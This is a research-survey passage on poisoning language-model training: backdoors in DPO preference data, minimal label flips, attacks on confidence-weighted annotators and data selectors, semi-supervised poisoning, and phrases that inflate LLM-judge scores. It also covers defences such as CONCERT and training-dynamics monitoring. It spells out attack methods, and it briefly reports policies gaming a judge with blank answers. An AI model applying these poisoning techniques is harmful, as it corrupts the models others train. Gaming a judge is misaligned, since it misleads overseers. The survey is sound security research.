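Flipping the labels of 0.5% of pairs did about as much harm when the pairs were selected as flipping 4% did when they were random. Random flips at 0.5% had no visible effect, so DPO without careful selection needed roughly as much poison as PPO. The eightfold difference therefore comes from choosing the pairs well. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection by reward gap against PPO, but it did not help, according to Pathmanathan and colleagues. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the extra step of learning a reward model makes PPO more resistant to poisoning, but they did not run PPO themselves.

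To select the pairs, the attacker also needs the clean dataset and a model similar to the victim's, because the most useful pairs differ between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either. The small percentages apply only to backdoors. Without a trigger, the attack needed to poison about 25% of the data even with selected pairs, which the researchers call impractical.

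Theoretical results on DPO are more mixed. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many pairs an attacker must add to force a chosen policy on the learner. Their results suggest that the further this policy is from the reference model, the more strongly DPO stays near the reference model under attack, compared with reward-model training. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of added pairs in that analysis grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This need not conflict with the finding that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough at any scale, because the attackers have different goals. Nika's attacker has to control the policy's choices across all prompts, while a backdoor changes behaviour only on prompts that contain a trigger, and the honest data gives no information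 about those prompts.

### The smallest number of flips

RankPoison and the DPO backdoor both use rules of thumb to choose which pairs to poison. Two studies from 2026 examine how few label flips could achieve the same result.

Kusaka and colleagues start with a simplified reward model. A language model turns each response into a fixed list of numbers, its features, and training adjusts only the final layer that combines them into a score. For each pair, let d be the features of response A minus those of response B, and let t be the share of annotators who prefer A, which is 1 or 0 when there is only one label. If r is the list of weights in the final layer, training on the Bradley-Terry loss settles where

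sum of t × d = sum of σ(r·d) × d

with both sums running over all the pairs. The labels appear only on the left, so two sets of labels with the same left-hand sum produce the same reward model. Suppose an attacker plans to flip two pairs with feature differences (1, 0) and (1, 1), both labelled in favour of A. If a third pair has the difference (2, 1) and the same label, flipping that one pair has exactly the same effect. The more pairs there are relative to the number of features, the more of these substitutions exist.

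Confidence weights would give an attacker another way to flip fewer labels. If each pair has a fixed weight, each term in both sums is multiplied by its pair's weight, so one flip on a heavily weighted pair can replace several on lightly weighted ones. The paper doesn't cover weights, but this follows from the equation.

The researchers framed finding the fewest label flips an attack needs as an optimization problem that standard software can solve, then applied this method to the 5% of labels selected by RankPoison. They trained three language models with DPO on each version of the data and measured how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

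| Dataset and model | Flips needed, % of labels | Increase in length, RankPoison | Increase in length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 4.3 | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 4.5 | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 4.6 | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 3.5 | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 3.5 | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 4.0 | 163% | 127% |

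The method saves 8% to 30% of the flips. As the theory predicts, it saves more on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907. It saved none on a third dataset, which has fewer training pairs than the models have features. However, the larger savings on HH-RLHF came with a weaker attack, and for Phi-3.5-mini the effect on length halved. The mathematics assumes fixed features and allows fractional labels, whereas DPO trains the whole model and real labels are binary. These results somewhat reduce the number of flips RankPoison needs, but a general change such as longer answers still requires far more poisoning than the 0.5% that worked for a backdoor.

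For DPO, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of label flips that an attacker needs. Let G be the length of the gradient that the clean data produces at the policy the attacker wants. In their log-linear model, one flip can offset at most 2β of G, so an exact attack needs at least G/(2β) flips. They also give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. These conditions hold when each flip has a small effect and different flips push in different directions. Because G also depends on β, lowering β does not necessarily raise the minimum, which is consistent with Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that backdoors are more effective at low β.

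Yang's team tested two search algorithms on small subsets of SHP by choosing a set of label flips in advance and checking whether the algorithms could recover it. With seven flips hidden among 50 pairs, both algorithms found all seven and no others. The policy trained on the attacked data was about 19 times further from the clean policy than from the intended one. An attacker can evidently find an efficient set of flips when one exists, at least in a simple model. But the team had ensured that one existed, and the seven flips made up 14% of the data.

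### When a trained annotator relabels the data

All these attacks depend on the altered labels reaching the model being trained. In CW-PO, a flipped label has an effect only if it is in the seed set, the human-labelled pairs used to train the annotator.

This is real protection as long as the annotator is clean. RankPoison tends to select pairs that a clean reward model scores almost equally, and a clean annotator would probably give those pairs very little weight whichever way it labelled them. The DPO backdoor uses pairs that a clean model scores far apart. A clean annotator would tend to give those pairs high weights but would restore the correct labels, unless the trigger in the prompt caused it to mislabel them.

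Relabelling is less effective against planted text. On SHP, a clean reward model scored the planted replies in *Best-of-Venom* higher than the rejected ones in about 80% of pairs, so an annotator that ranks replies similarly would keep most of those labels. Pairs that work without a wrong label are a separate problem.

An attacker who wants to change labels therefore has to reach the seed set. Afzali and colleagues give an example seed set of 34,000 pairs, or 20% of HH-RLHF. Altering 340 of its labels would corrupt 1% of the seed set but only 0.2% of the full dataset, and those labels would help train the annotator of the other 136,000 pairs. If every pair had a human label and the attacker didn't know which ones would end up in the seed set, only about a fifth of the altered labels would land there. But the method is meant to avoid paying for the other labels, so a developer who uses it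 as intended collects human labels only for the seed set. A dishonest human annotator who labels 340 pairs then supplies five times the share of human labels that they would in a fully human-labelled dataset.

Flipping seed labels could lead the annotator to produce labels that are both wrong and confident. Suppose 800 of the seed pairs mention a certain brand in exactly one response. Honest annotators don't care about the brand, so the chosen response mentions it in 400 pairs. The attacker flips 340 of the other 400 labels, which raises the total to 740 of 800 pairs, or 92.5%. If nothing else in those pairs affects the trained annotator's scores, its training loss is lowest when it gives the response with the brand a 92.5% chance of winning. The confidence weight is then 2 × 0.925 − 1 = 0.85.

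If the brand is equally common in the rest of the data, 3,200 of the 136,000 pairs are labelled in its favour, each with a weight of 0.85. About 1,600 of those labels would otherwise have gone against the brand, nearly five for every label the attacker flipped. If the honest pairs have a mean weight of 0.245 to 0.38, as in the earlier examples, the 3,200 pairs make up 2.4% of the data but 5% to 8% of the total weight.

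These results come from arithmetic, not from a measured attack. Real responses differ in many ways besides a brand name, and a small annotator that agrees with people on less than 70% of pairs might not learn the brand preference so cleanly. It could also learn a broader preference, such as one for brand names in general.

In the example, the annotator is perfectly calibrated against the poisoned labels. A developer who tested it on a held-out part of the seed set would find that its labels favouring the brand with 92.5% confidence matched the human labels 92.5% of the time, because the held-out part would contain flipped labels too. Only labels from a source the attacker hadn't touched would reveal the problem.

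Two of the experiments above suggest that something like this can happen. The reward models in *Best-of-Venom*, trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss as CW-PO's annotator, strongly preferred the planted replies while keeping normal accuracy on ordinary pairs. The published figures show how often they preferred those replies, but not by what margin. Pathmanathan and colleagues come closer to measuring confidence. They tried to filter out poisoned pairs by training loss, and removing the pairs with the highest loss missed most of them. Removing those with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the pairs they had chosen to poison by DPO margin. A low loss means a large margin in favour of the label, so the poisoned model was unusually confident about many of its wrong labels. However, the same filter failed on randomly chosen poisoned pairs, and it measured confidence on pairs the model had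 trained on, whereas a CW-PO annotator labels new ones.

A poisoned annotator would also affect CW-PO's policy twice. The policy first learns to imitate the responses the annotator chose, then goes through preference training, and the confidence weight applies only to the second stage. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their attack became less effective when the reward model and the language model learned from separate data. CW-PO doesn't separate the data this way, because the same annotator picks the examples for both stages.

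In Afzali and colleagues' tests, OPT-125M agreed with people on 63.1% of pairs after training on a seed set of 20% of the data, 64.8% with 30%, and 64.9% with 50%. Accuracy alone gives little reason to pay for more than 30%, but the extra labels would also dilute an attack of fixed size, since 340 flipped labels are 1% of a 34,000-pair seed set and only 0.4% of an 85,000-pair set. The researchers also recommend reusing a trained annotator on new data, which saves money but would carry any poison into every later dataset it labels.

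Small annotators may also be easier targets because they have fewer features. Kusaka and colleagues found that attackers can flip fewer labels when the reward model has fewer features, and in their synthetic tests this reduction appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. OPT-125M has 768 features in its final layer, so a seed set of 34,000 pairs is well past that point. However, their result holds for fixed features and may not carry over to CW-PO, which trains the whole annotator.

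### Annotators who earn their weight by agreeing

Developers can also weight annotators instead of preference pairs. When several annotators judge each item, a common approach is to estimate each one's reliability from how often they agree with the others, and to give more weight to the reliable ones. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked two such schemes in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*. They used numerical ratings, not preference pairs, but the weakness is in how the schemes assign weights.

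One of the schemes, called CRH, starts with equal weights and takes a weighted average of the ratings for each item. It then adds up the squared distances between each worker's ratings and those averages, and sets

worker's weight = log(total distance of all workers / distance of this worker)

The method alternates between estimating the consensus from the workers' weighted labels and weighting each worker by their distance from that consensus, until the results stop changing. If the workers' distances total 1,000, a worker with a distance of 100 gets a weight of 2.3 and a worker with a distance of 20 gets 3.9. The only evidence of a worker's reliability is agreement with a consensus that the worker helps to form.

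The attack injects fake workers whose ratings an optimizer chooses jointly. On items where they are unlikely to change the result, they rate much as everyone else does, which raises their weights. The higher weights then give their ratings more influence on the items where they can change the result. When a fifth of the workers were malicious, their reliability scores ended up higher than those of the honest workers.

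In one dataset, 38 people rated the emotion in short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers (four fake accounts), the average squared change in the targeted results was 93.69, or a typical shift of about 9.7 points. That shift is noticeable but modest on a 200-point scale, and it would matter most for texts near the middle, where ten points can turn a slightly positive result negative. The attacker in this test knew every honest rating. Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only some of the ratings on the targeted items, and the damage grew with the share they could see.

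Preference datasets can have a similar weakness without any formal reliability score. HelpSteer2, for example, averages only the three closest of up to five judgements per pair. If three colluding annotators all mark the worse response as "much better", their judgements are the three closest, and the average excludes the two honest ones. The pair then enters training with the wrong label and the maximum weight. Random assignment makes this rare while colluders are few. If 10% of a large pool collude and each pair gets five random annotators, at least three of the five will be colluders on 0.9% of pairs. If 20% collude, the share rises to 5.8%. The share would be much higher if annotators could choose which pairs to label.

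Fang and colleagues propose two defences. The first sorts the ratings for each item from lowest to highest, splits them into a few groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. Extreme ratings end up in the outer groups, where they have little effect on the median. The second measures how much the results change when each worker is removed, and discards the workers with the most influence. The second defence reduced the error further, but it assumes the developer knows an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious. It could also discard an honest expert who often has good reason to disagree with the crowd.

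Both defences weaken as the number of attackers grows. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, the median method still left a mean squared error of 14.57, which is a root-mean-square error of nearly four degrees. When workers choose between two responses, the median method comes close to a majority vote, because once the votes are sorted, nearly every group contains votes for only one response. It would therefore protect preference labels mainly by ignoring the reliability weights.

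## Crafted examples that win high confidence without changed labels

CW-PO uses human labels only in the seed set, so an outsider who supplies the remaining pairs has no labels to falsify. But the supplier still controls the text, which the annotator uses to assign both a label and a weight. An attacker therefore needs examples that the victim's own system will label or select in the attacker's favour. Researchers have carried out such attacks on image classifiers that label their own training data and on programs that select training data for chatbots. They have also attacked DPO using only correctly labelled pairs.

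### Confidence that spreads along a chain of images

The clearest precedent comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The model guesses a label for each unlabelled example and, once it is confident enough, trains on the guess as if a person had supplied it. One such method, UDA, uses a 95% confidence threshold.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, used this process to make models misclassify a picture of the attacker's choice. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of a truck as a bird. They take a photograph of a bird from the labelled data and blend it with the truck in different proportions:

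blend = (1 − α) × bird + α × truck

As α rises from 0 to 1, this produces a chain of images that starts with the bird and ends with the truck. The attacker adds the whole chain to the unlabelled data.

The model first learns to classify the bird image, which is correctly labeled. Because it tends to give similar images similar predictions, its confidence in "bird" also rises for the nearest blend. When that confidence passes the threshold, the model starts to train on the blend as a bird, which raises its confidence that the next blend is a bird. In a training run that Carlini tracked, the model recognized the starting image after ten passes through the data and gave the target image the attacker's label after about 80, although nobody had supplied a false label.

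The attack needs very little data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, an attack using about 50 images (0.1% of the data) succeeded in seven of eight trials against FixMatch, the most accurate method in the study. Across eight combinations of method and dataset, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the unlabelled data and 91% of the time with 0.5%. Each combination had only eight trials, so small differences between them mean little. Carlini also trained 1,600 models for a shorter time, one for each pairing of 40 starting images with 40 targets, and the attack worked in 51% of them. Some starting images worked with almost any target and others with almost none, for reasons he couldn't identify.

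The chain must not have gaps. When too few blends were near the target, the attacker's label spread about nine-tenths of the way and stopped. The best arrangement placed blends three times as densely around the starting image as around the target. For a fixed number of images, a single chain worked better than several.

The basic attack requires knowing one image in the labelled data. An attacker who doesn't know one can start the chain from another picture of a bird, but a blend in the middle may pass the confidence threshold by chance with a third label, such as "frog", which then spreads in both directions. Carlini reduced this problem by adding more chains to support the starting image. With 1% of the data, about half of these attacks produced the label he wanted, and all of them made the model misclassify the target.

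More accurate training methods were easier to attack. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three newest methods but rarely worked on four older ones, which reached about 60% accuracy at best. The newer methods also became less vulnerable when Carlini deliberately made them less accurate. He suggests that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, which would include anything an attacker has added. More human labels often made the attack less successful. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded against a method called MixMatch in five of eight trials with 40 labelled images and in one of eight with 4,000, although it succeeded against FixMatch in seven of eight trials in both cases.

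Having people check every unlabelled image would prevent the attack but remove the reason for using unlabelled data. Carlini's main defence instead monitors how the model's predictions change during training. If image A influences image B, a change in the prediction for A should lead to a similar change for B one epoch (a full pass through the data) later. The defence records the changes for every unlabelled image and measures the squared distance between A's changes and B's changes an epoch later. It then averages this distance over each image's five closest neighbours.

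An ordinary image depends a little on many others, so its average distance is fairly large, at about 0.02. The poisoned images depend almost entirely on one another, and their average distances were all below 0.0002. When the attack had succeeded, this measure separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly. When the attack had failed, it still flagged every poisoned image, but also 0.1% of the clean ones. Developers must then remove the suspicious images and retrain, which doubles the training time. The clean images that came closest to being wrongly flagged were near-duplicates, whose predictions naturally change together. Carlini expects later attacks to get around the defence.

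Standard CW-PO isn't vulnerable to this attack because its annotator learns only from the seed set, so a label can't spread from one pair to the next. It would become vulnerable if a developer retrained the annotator in rounds on its own most confident labels.

### Triggers on correctly labelled images

*The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2022) describes a simpler attack that needs no chain. The attacker takes images that belong to the target class, adds a faint repeating grid to them, and puts them in the unlabelled data. The model labels these images correctly and becomes confident about them. As it trains on them further, it learns to associate the class with the grid, which is a simpler pattern than the features of a bird or a truck. Adding the grid to a picture from any other class then causes the model to misclassify it.

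Poisoning 0.2% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time in most combinations of algorithm and dataset. The attacker did not need to see the victim's data or know the model's design. Five existing defences did not stop the attack. Earlier backdoor attacks, including one designed for semi-supervised learning, failed under the same conditions, partly because they relied on images from the wrong classes. An attacker who does not control the labels does better with images that the model will label correctly.

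Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied how far an attacker should alter such images. They put a trigger in the four corners of 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and disturbed the rest of each picture to make it harder to recognize. On average, the backdoor worked 73.7% of the time with no disturbance and 93.6% with a moderate one. The attack failed with a strong disturbance because the model confidently assigned the images to many different classes, so the trigger no longer predicted any one of them.

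The backdoor also formed suddenly. The trigger had little effect for much of the training, but then nearly all the poisoned images switched to the attacker's class within a short time, including some that the model had confidently placed in another class. Connor and Emanuele suggest that defenders could look for examples whose labels change this quickly.

*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence for images that disturbs certain frequencies in every unlabelled image, which breaks the link between the trigger and the class. This reduced one attack's success rate from 99.78% to 0% without harming accuracy. Rewording every response might work similarly for text, but features such as praise for a brand would survive the rewording.

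The trigger attacks are more relevant to CW-PO than the chain is, because they work even if no label spreads. In a preference dataset, the equivalent would be a pair in which the clearly better response also contains a certain phrase. The phrase would be a bundled trait, like the keyword in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, but planted by an outside supplier.

### Records written to please a data selector

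A data selector can exclude a record from training entirely, whereas a confidence weight adjusts how much a pair counts. Developers use selectors mainly for instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. The selector scores every record in a large pool, and the developer trains on only the highest-scoring ones. This should improve quality and exclude harmful records.

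In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) show that a dishonest supplier can get the selector to choose harmful records, an attack they call utility-hijacking. For each instruction, the supplier looks at the style of high-scoring records, generates several responses that contain the harmful content, scores them with the selector or a copy of it, and submits the highest-scoring one that is still harmful. The supplier can't change the selector or the clean data and never sees which records the developer selected. The researchers tested the attack with three kinds of harmful record, which taught a model to refuse harmless requests, repeat false facts, or write insecure code.

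Their analysis, which they call CREST, measures how much the selector concentrates the poison. Let r be the poisoned share of the pool, Sp the share of poisoned records that the selector keeps, and Sc the share of clean records that it keeps. The concentration E is the poisoned share of the selected data divided by r:

E = Sp / (r × Sp + (1 − r) × Sc)

The denominator is the share of the whole pool that the selector keeps. If the selector keeps poisoned and clean records at the same rate, E is 1. The formula has the same form as the weight-share formula but uses the chance of selection instead of the mean weight.

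In the insecure-code test, the pool had 1,488 records, of which 93 were poisoned, so r was 0.0625. A selector called DEITA kept 223 records, including all 93 poisoned ones. That gives Sp = 1 and Sc = 130/1,395 = 0.0932, so

E = 1 / (0.0625 × 1 + 0.9375 × 0.0932) = 6.67

The poison rose from 6.25% of the pool to 42% of the training data. No attack could have done better here, because Sp can't exceed 1 and the selector kept 15% of the pool, which limits E to 1/0.15. A stricter selector would raise the limit. If it kept only 5% of this pool, poisoned records could make up the whole selection, and E could reach 16.

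The results depended heavily on the combination of selector and harmful content. DEITA and AlpaGasus rate the quality of a record, while IFD looks for records that are difficult for a model. The main results were:

| Harmful content | Selector | Concentration (E) | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Refusing harmless requests | DEITA | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
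| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | TruthfulQA score fell 7.2 points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | TruthfulQA score fell 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | Not tested |

DEITA kept slightly less than its share of the refusal records but all of the insecure code, and IFD did almost the reverse, so a developer can't solve the problem by finding one safe selector. General ability tests would not reveal the problem, because knowledge and programming scores barely changed.

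Tailoring the refusal records to the selector made them far more likely to be selected. With IFD, tailored records reached a concentration of 6.07, compared with 1.21 for untailored ones. Because the selector kept 15% of the pool, these concentrations mean that it kept about 91% of the tailored records and 18% of the untailored ones. About a tenth of the pool was poisoned, so the tailored records must have made up more than half of the final training data, which helps explain why a model trained on it refused 94% of harmless requests.

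In one refusal test, choosing the same number of records at random reduced the concentration to 1.11 and refusals from 19% to 1%. In a false-facts test, Ren and colleagues held the number of poisoned records at 200 and varied only how they were chosen. The TruthfulQA score fell by 5.5 points whether the records were picked by IFD or at random. This test used one training run per condition, but it suggests that the selector does damage by letting in more poisoned records, not by finding the most harmful ones.

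As with Carlini's attack, a better model was no safer. When IFD used larger models to score the records and kept the top 5%, the concentration of false facts rose from 2.84 to 7.04. A small supplier can also gain more per record, since the concentration was 10.78 when only 1% of the pool was poisoned.

Ren and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which selectors would be vulnerable. They set a cut-off at the top 15% of the clean records and measured the share of poisoned records that scored above it. That share was at least 59.6% in the three cases where the selector concentrated the poison and at most 0.8% in the three where it did not. A developer could use this check before training to see how a selector handles a known attack. The check can't detect an unknown attack, because it requires knowing which records are poisoned.

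### Auditing suppliers and making two selectors agree

The same team's defence, CONCERT, has two parts. The first is an audit that compares the number of records selected from each supplier with the number expected by chance. In the insecure-code example, a supplier with 93 of the 1,488 records would have about 14 of the 223 selected records by chance, so the selection of all 93 would be an obvious warning. An honest supplier with unusually good data would also stand out, so the audit only marks suppliers for review.

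An attacker can weaken the audit by spreading the records over several accounts. With six suppliers, the audit detected the false-facts attack 48% of the time and the insecure-code attack 34% of the time, using the more lenient of two statistical corrections for testing many suppliers at once. With the stricter correction, the detection rates fell to 29% and 17%.

The other part ranks every record with two selectors and uses the worse of the two ranks, without needing to know where the record came from. A record in the top 1% for one selector but only the top 60% for the other counts as a top-60% record. The developer keeps the best records on this combined measure until the training set is full. CONCERT chooses the second selector by finding the one whose rankings have the lowest correlation with those of the first. This step uses only the scores and requires no labelled examples of poison.

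With DEITA as the first selector, the rule reduced the concentration of false facts from 3.59 to 0.67 and that of insecure code from 6.67 to 0. The harm to the model's truthfulness fell by 75%, and its insecure answers fell from as many as 56 out of 90 to none. CONCERT also retained 96% of DEITA's high-value clean records in the false-facts test and 90% in the code test, whereas switching to the second selector retained 51% and 60%. Averaging the two ranks instead of using the worse one let seven insecure-code records through.

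The choice of partner also matters. DEITA and IFD both concentrated false facts by a factor of about 3.6, so requiring those two to agree might do little against that attack. CONCERT's correlation rule led to AlpaGasus instead, which had rejected most of the false facts. Low correlation across the whole pool does not guarantee that a partner will reject the poison, because two selectors can disagree about most records and still both score the poison highly.

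Ren and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew both selectors and chose the candidates with the best combined rank. For insecure code, the defence let nothing through with 4, 8, 16 or 32 candidates per instruction. For false facts, the concentration rose from 0.44 to 0.56, still well below the 1.64 that the first selector alone allowed in that pool.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle. In the code case, the only available partner was IFD, which had already rejected every insecure record. The attacker also had to choose among responses from a fixed generator and could not rewrite them to satisfy both selectors.

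In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite harmful instruction records in two stages. In the first, they looked for versions whose effect on the target model's gradient resembled that of known harmful examples. In the second, they kept this effect while raising the score from a quality rater called DataMan. They then mixed the best 100 records with 1,900 clean ones.

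When the selector discarded 90% of the data, 91 or 92 of the 100 rewritten records survived and made up nearly half of what remained. Of 100 unmodified harmful records, six survived when the selector discarded 30%, and none did at 90%. Models trained on the filtered data with rewritten records had average harmfulness ratings between 3.30 and 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, while models trained on clean data filtered the same way averaged about 1.7. For Llama 2, strict filtering strengthened the attack, raising the rating from 2.55 to 3.30. Records that started out harmless survived almost as often after rewriting, but they had much weaker effects.

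The rewritten records also kept their advantage under two other quality-based selectors, one of them DEITA, although the attack had not used those selectors' scores. Two quality-based selectors might therefore both favor the same poisoned record. Li and colleagues did not test their records against CONCERT, which deliberately looks for selectors that disagree, so it is unclear whether the attack would succeed against it.

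### Correctly ordered pairs that reverse a preference

The selector studies used instruction data, and the semi-supervised learning studies used image classification. *DPOison-VL* is closer to confidence-weighted training because it attacks DPO, in models that answer questions about images.

One of its attacks makes a model describe red traffic lights as green. Each poisoned pair contains a picture of a green light and a question about its colour. The chosen response says the light is green and the rejected response says it is red, so a person checking the pair would find nothing wrong. The attacker changes only the picture, by at most 8 steps on the 256-step scale for each colour value, which is hard to see.

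To find the right change, the attacker calculates the direction that would move the model toward preferring "green" for pictures of red lights. They then adjust the picture of the green light until DPO training on that pair pushes the model in nearly the same direction. From a pool of such pairs, they select those that push the model most strongly. The calculation requires a copy of the model from before preference training, which is easy to get when the developer starts from a public model.

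The clean training set had 12,283 pairs, so a poisoning rate of 2% is about 246 extra pairs. At that rate, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters described red lights as green 98.0% of the time and still described green lights correctly 97.2% of the time. Without altered pictures, the same kind of pairs succeeded only 1% of the time, and random alterations did no better. The attack also made models identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden (79.8% with 2% poison) and describe red cars as blue (66.5% with 5%). It worked about as well with correct labels as with flipped ones, which gave success rates of 98.5%, 83.8% and 64.0% on the three tasks.

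Pictures altered for this model had less effect on three others, where they raised the attack's success rate by 12 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Common defences were unreliable. Compressing the pictures mostly stopped the attack on car colours but not the other two attacks. The best of three filters for unusual images, when set to remove 10% of the data, caught only about 13% of the poisoned pictures, while random removal would catch about 10%.

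Confidence weights might make the problem worse. Whether a light is green or red is a simple question, so a competent annotator should be nearly certain about these pairs. If the poisoned pairs each had a weight of 0.964 and honest pairs had the mean weights of the earlier examples, the poisoned 2% would hold 5% to 7% of the total weight. Calibration would not help, because the labels are correct.

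The method does not transfer directly to text, where an attacker can't make changes too small to see. The nearest equivalent is probably an experiment by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who steered a model by selecting ordinary preference pairs that each had a tiny effect in the same direction.

### Applying these attacks to confidence-weighted pairs

Of these experiments, only those in *DPOison-VL* trained on preference pairs, and any conclusion about confidence-weighted training is an inference. But utility-hijacking would not be hard to try on CW-PO. The supplier would write several versions of a response containing the unwanted content, score them with a copy of the annotator, and submit the version with the largest margin over the other response in the pair.

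Suppose the margin in favour of the unwanted response is normally distributed across drafts, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest margin among 16 drafts would average about 2.3, which gives a weight of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for a margin of 0.5. Generating 16 drafts costs almost nothing, and the supplier doesn't need to train a model.

Pairs also give the supplier an advantage that single records don't. A selector scores each record separately, so a poisoned record has to look valuable in its own right. The weight in CW-PO depends on the difference between two scores, and the supplier may have written both responses. A mediocre answer that praises a brand can win by a wide margin if the alternative is rambling and off-topic. People would agree with the label, so checking it wouldn't help. (If an LLM judge does the labelling, even a worthless response can sometimes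 win, which is a separate problem.)

It is less clear how much the policy would learn from such a pair. DPO can fit it by making the rambling response less likely, without making the praise more likely. The policy would probably also learn the pair quickly, and the pair's gradient would then shrink. But the praise would still have its full effect in CW-PO's earlier imitation stage, however bad the rambling response was.

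The supplier also needs a good enough copy of the annotator. CW-PO's annotators start from public models, so if the seed set comes from a public dataset such as HH-RLHF, anyone can train a similar one. Keeping the seed labels private would make this harder but might not stop the attack. False-fact records that Ren and colleagues tailored using an 8-billion-parameter model still reached a concentration of 7.07 when tested against a 32-billion-parameter model.

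A developer can remove much of the supplier's control by having the supplier provide only the prompts and generating both responses in-house. The supplier could then no longer pair a planted answer with a weak alternative, but could still add triggers to the prompts or submit many easy questions on a favourite topic.

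## Wrong answers that LLM judges accept, and how a policy learns to give them

A supplier who writes 16 drafts and submits the one with the widest margin is searching for the annotator's mistakes. Reinforcement learning runs a similar search without a supplier. The policy writes thousands of responses, an LLM judge decides which to reward, and training makes the rewarded kind more common. If the judge accepts some worthless kind of answer and the policy happens to write one, the policy can end up writing little else. In some experiments, policies that at first solved maths problems eventually submitted blank answers, which the judge marked as correct.

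### How a judge's scores become a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives a score to everything in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. When a developer asks a judge for a one-word verdict, the outcome depends on the scores of two words, "yes" and "no". If those are the only options, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)) = σ(z_yes − z_no)

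where z_yes and z_no are the two scores. This is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the gap between two words' scores in place of the margin between two responses' scores. A judge can also compare two responses, and then the words are names for the responses, such as "A" and "B". Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe both kinds of judge in the same way: the model scores each possible verdict and returns the one with the highest score.

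The gap between the judge's logits for "yes" and "no" is a natural measure of its confidence. A gap of 0.1 in favour of "yes" means a 52% probability of "yes", and a gap of 4 means 98%. A study that counts false positives would treat both verdicts the same. If a developer put the gap into the CW-PO formula, the weights would be 0.05 and 0.96.

A wrong answer can produce a large gap because no separate step checks whether the answer is right. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the gap as a weighted sum of the values in the judge's final hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the model computes from everything it has read. Training sets the weights so that the sum usually gives the right verdict on ordinary answers. But wording and formatting unrelated to the question can also shift those values in a way that widens the gap.

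The researchers compared the hidden states of three judges with and without strings that had fooled each judge. Between 40% and 60% of the variation in the shift between the two states lay along a single direction, and the average shift pointed slightly but consistently towards "yes". They examined only strings that had already worked, so the results describe successful attacks but don't show what made them succeed.

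Judges also tend to err towards acceptance on ordinary answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers, and the rest were rejecting right ones.

### Phrases that raise the score of any text

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise a judge's rating when added to the end of any text. Their main judge, the 3-billion-parameter model FlanT5-xl, rated summaries and chat replies from 1 to 5. They averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, instead of taking the most likely one, so their results show changes in the judge's confidence as well as its verdict.

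Adding a four-word phrase to chat replies raised their average rating from 2.93 to 4.63, and adding another phrase to summaries raised theirs from 3.73 to 4.74. The attack was much weaker when the judge compared two texts and only one had the phrase. The average probability that the judge preferred the altered text rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that comparisons are harder to fool because the phrase has to work whatever the other text is. If the judge considered a pair a tie, a shift of seven percentage points would produce a CW-PO weight of only 0.14.

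The annotator in CW-PO probably lacks this protection. It scores each response separately and then subtracts, so a phrase that adds two points to any response's score also adds two points to the margin. This is an inference from how the method works, since nobody has run the attack on such an annotator.

The phrases also worked, to varying degrees, on judges other than the one used to find them, including GPT-3.5. They transferred well when the judges rated whether a chat reply continued the conversation, less well for overall quality, and unevenly for summaries. The researchers tried to detect altered texts by using another language model to measure how unnatural each text was. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of altered texts that were flagged with the share of flagged texts that were altered, were between about 0.70 and 0.82. Half the texts were altered, so flagging every text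 would have scored 0.67. The detector was therefore only modestly useful, even against an attacker who didn't try to evade it.

### Answers with no content

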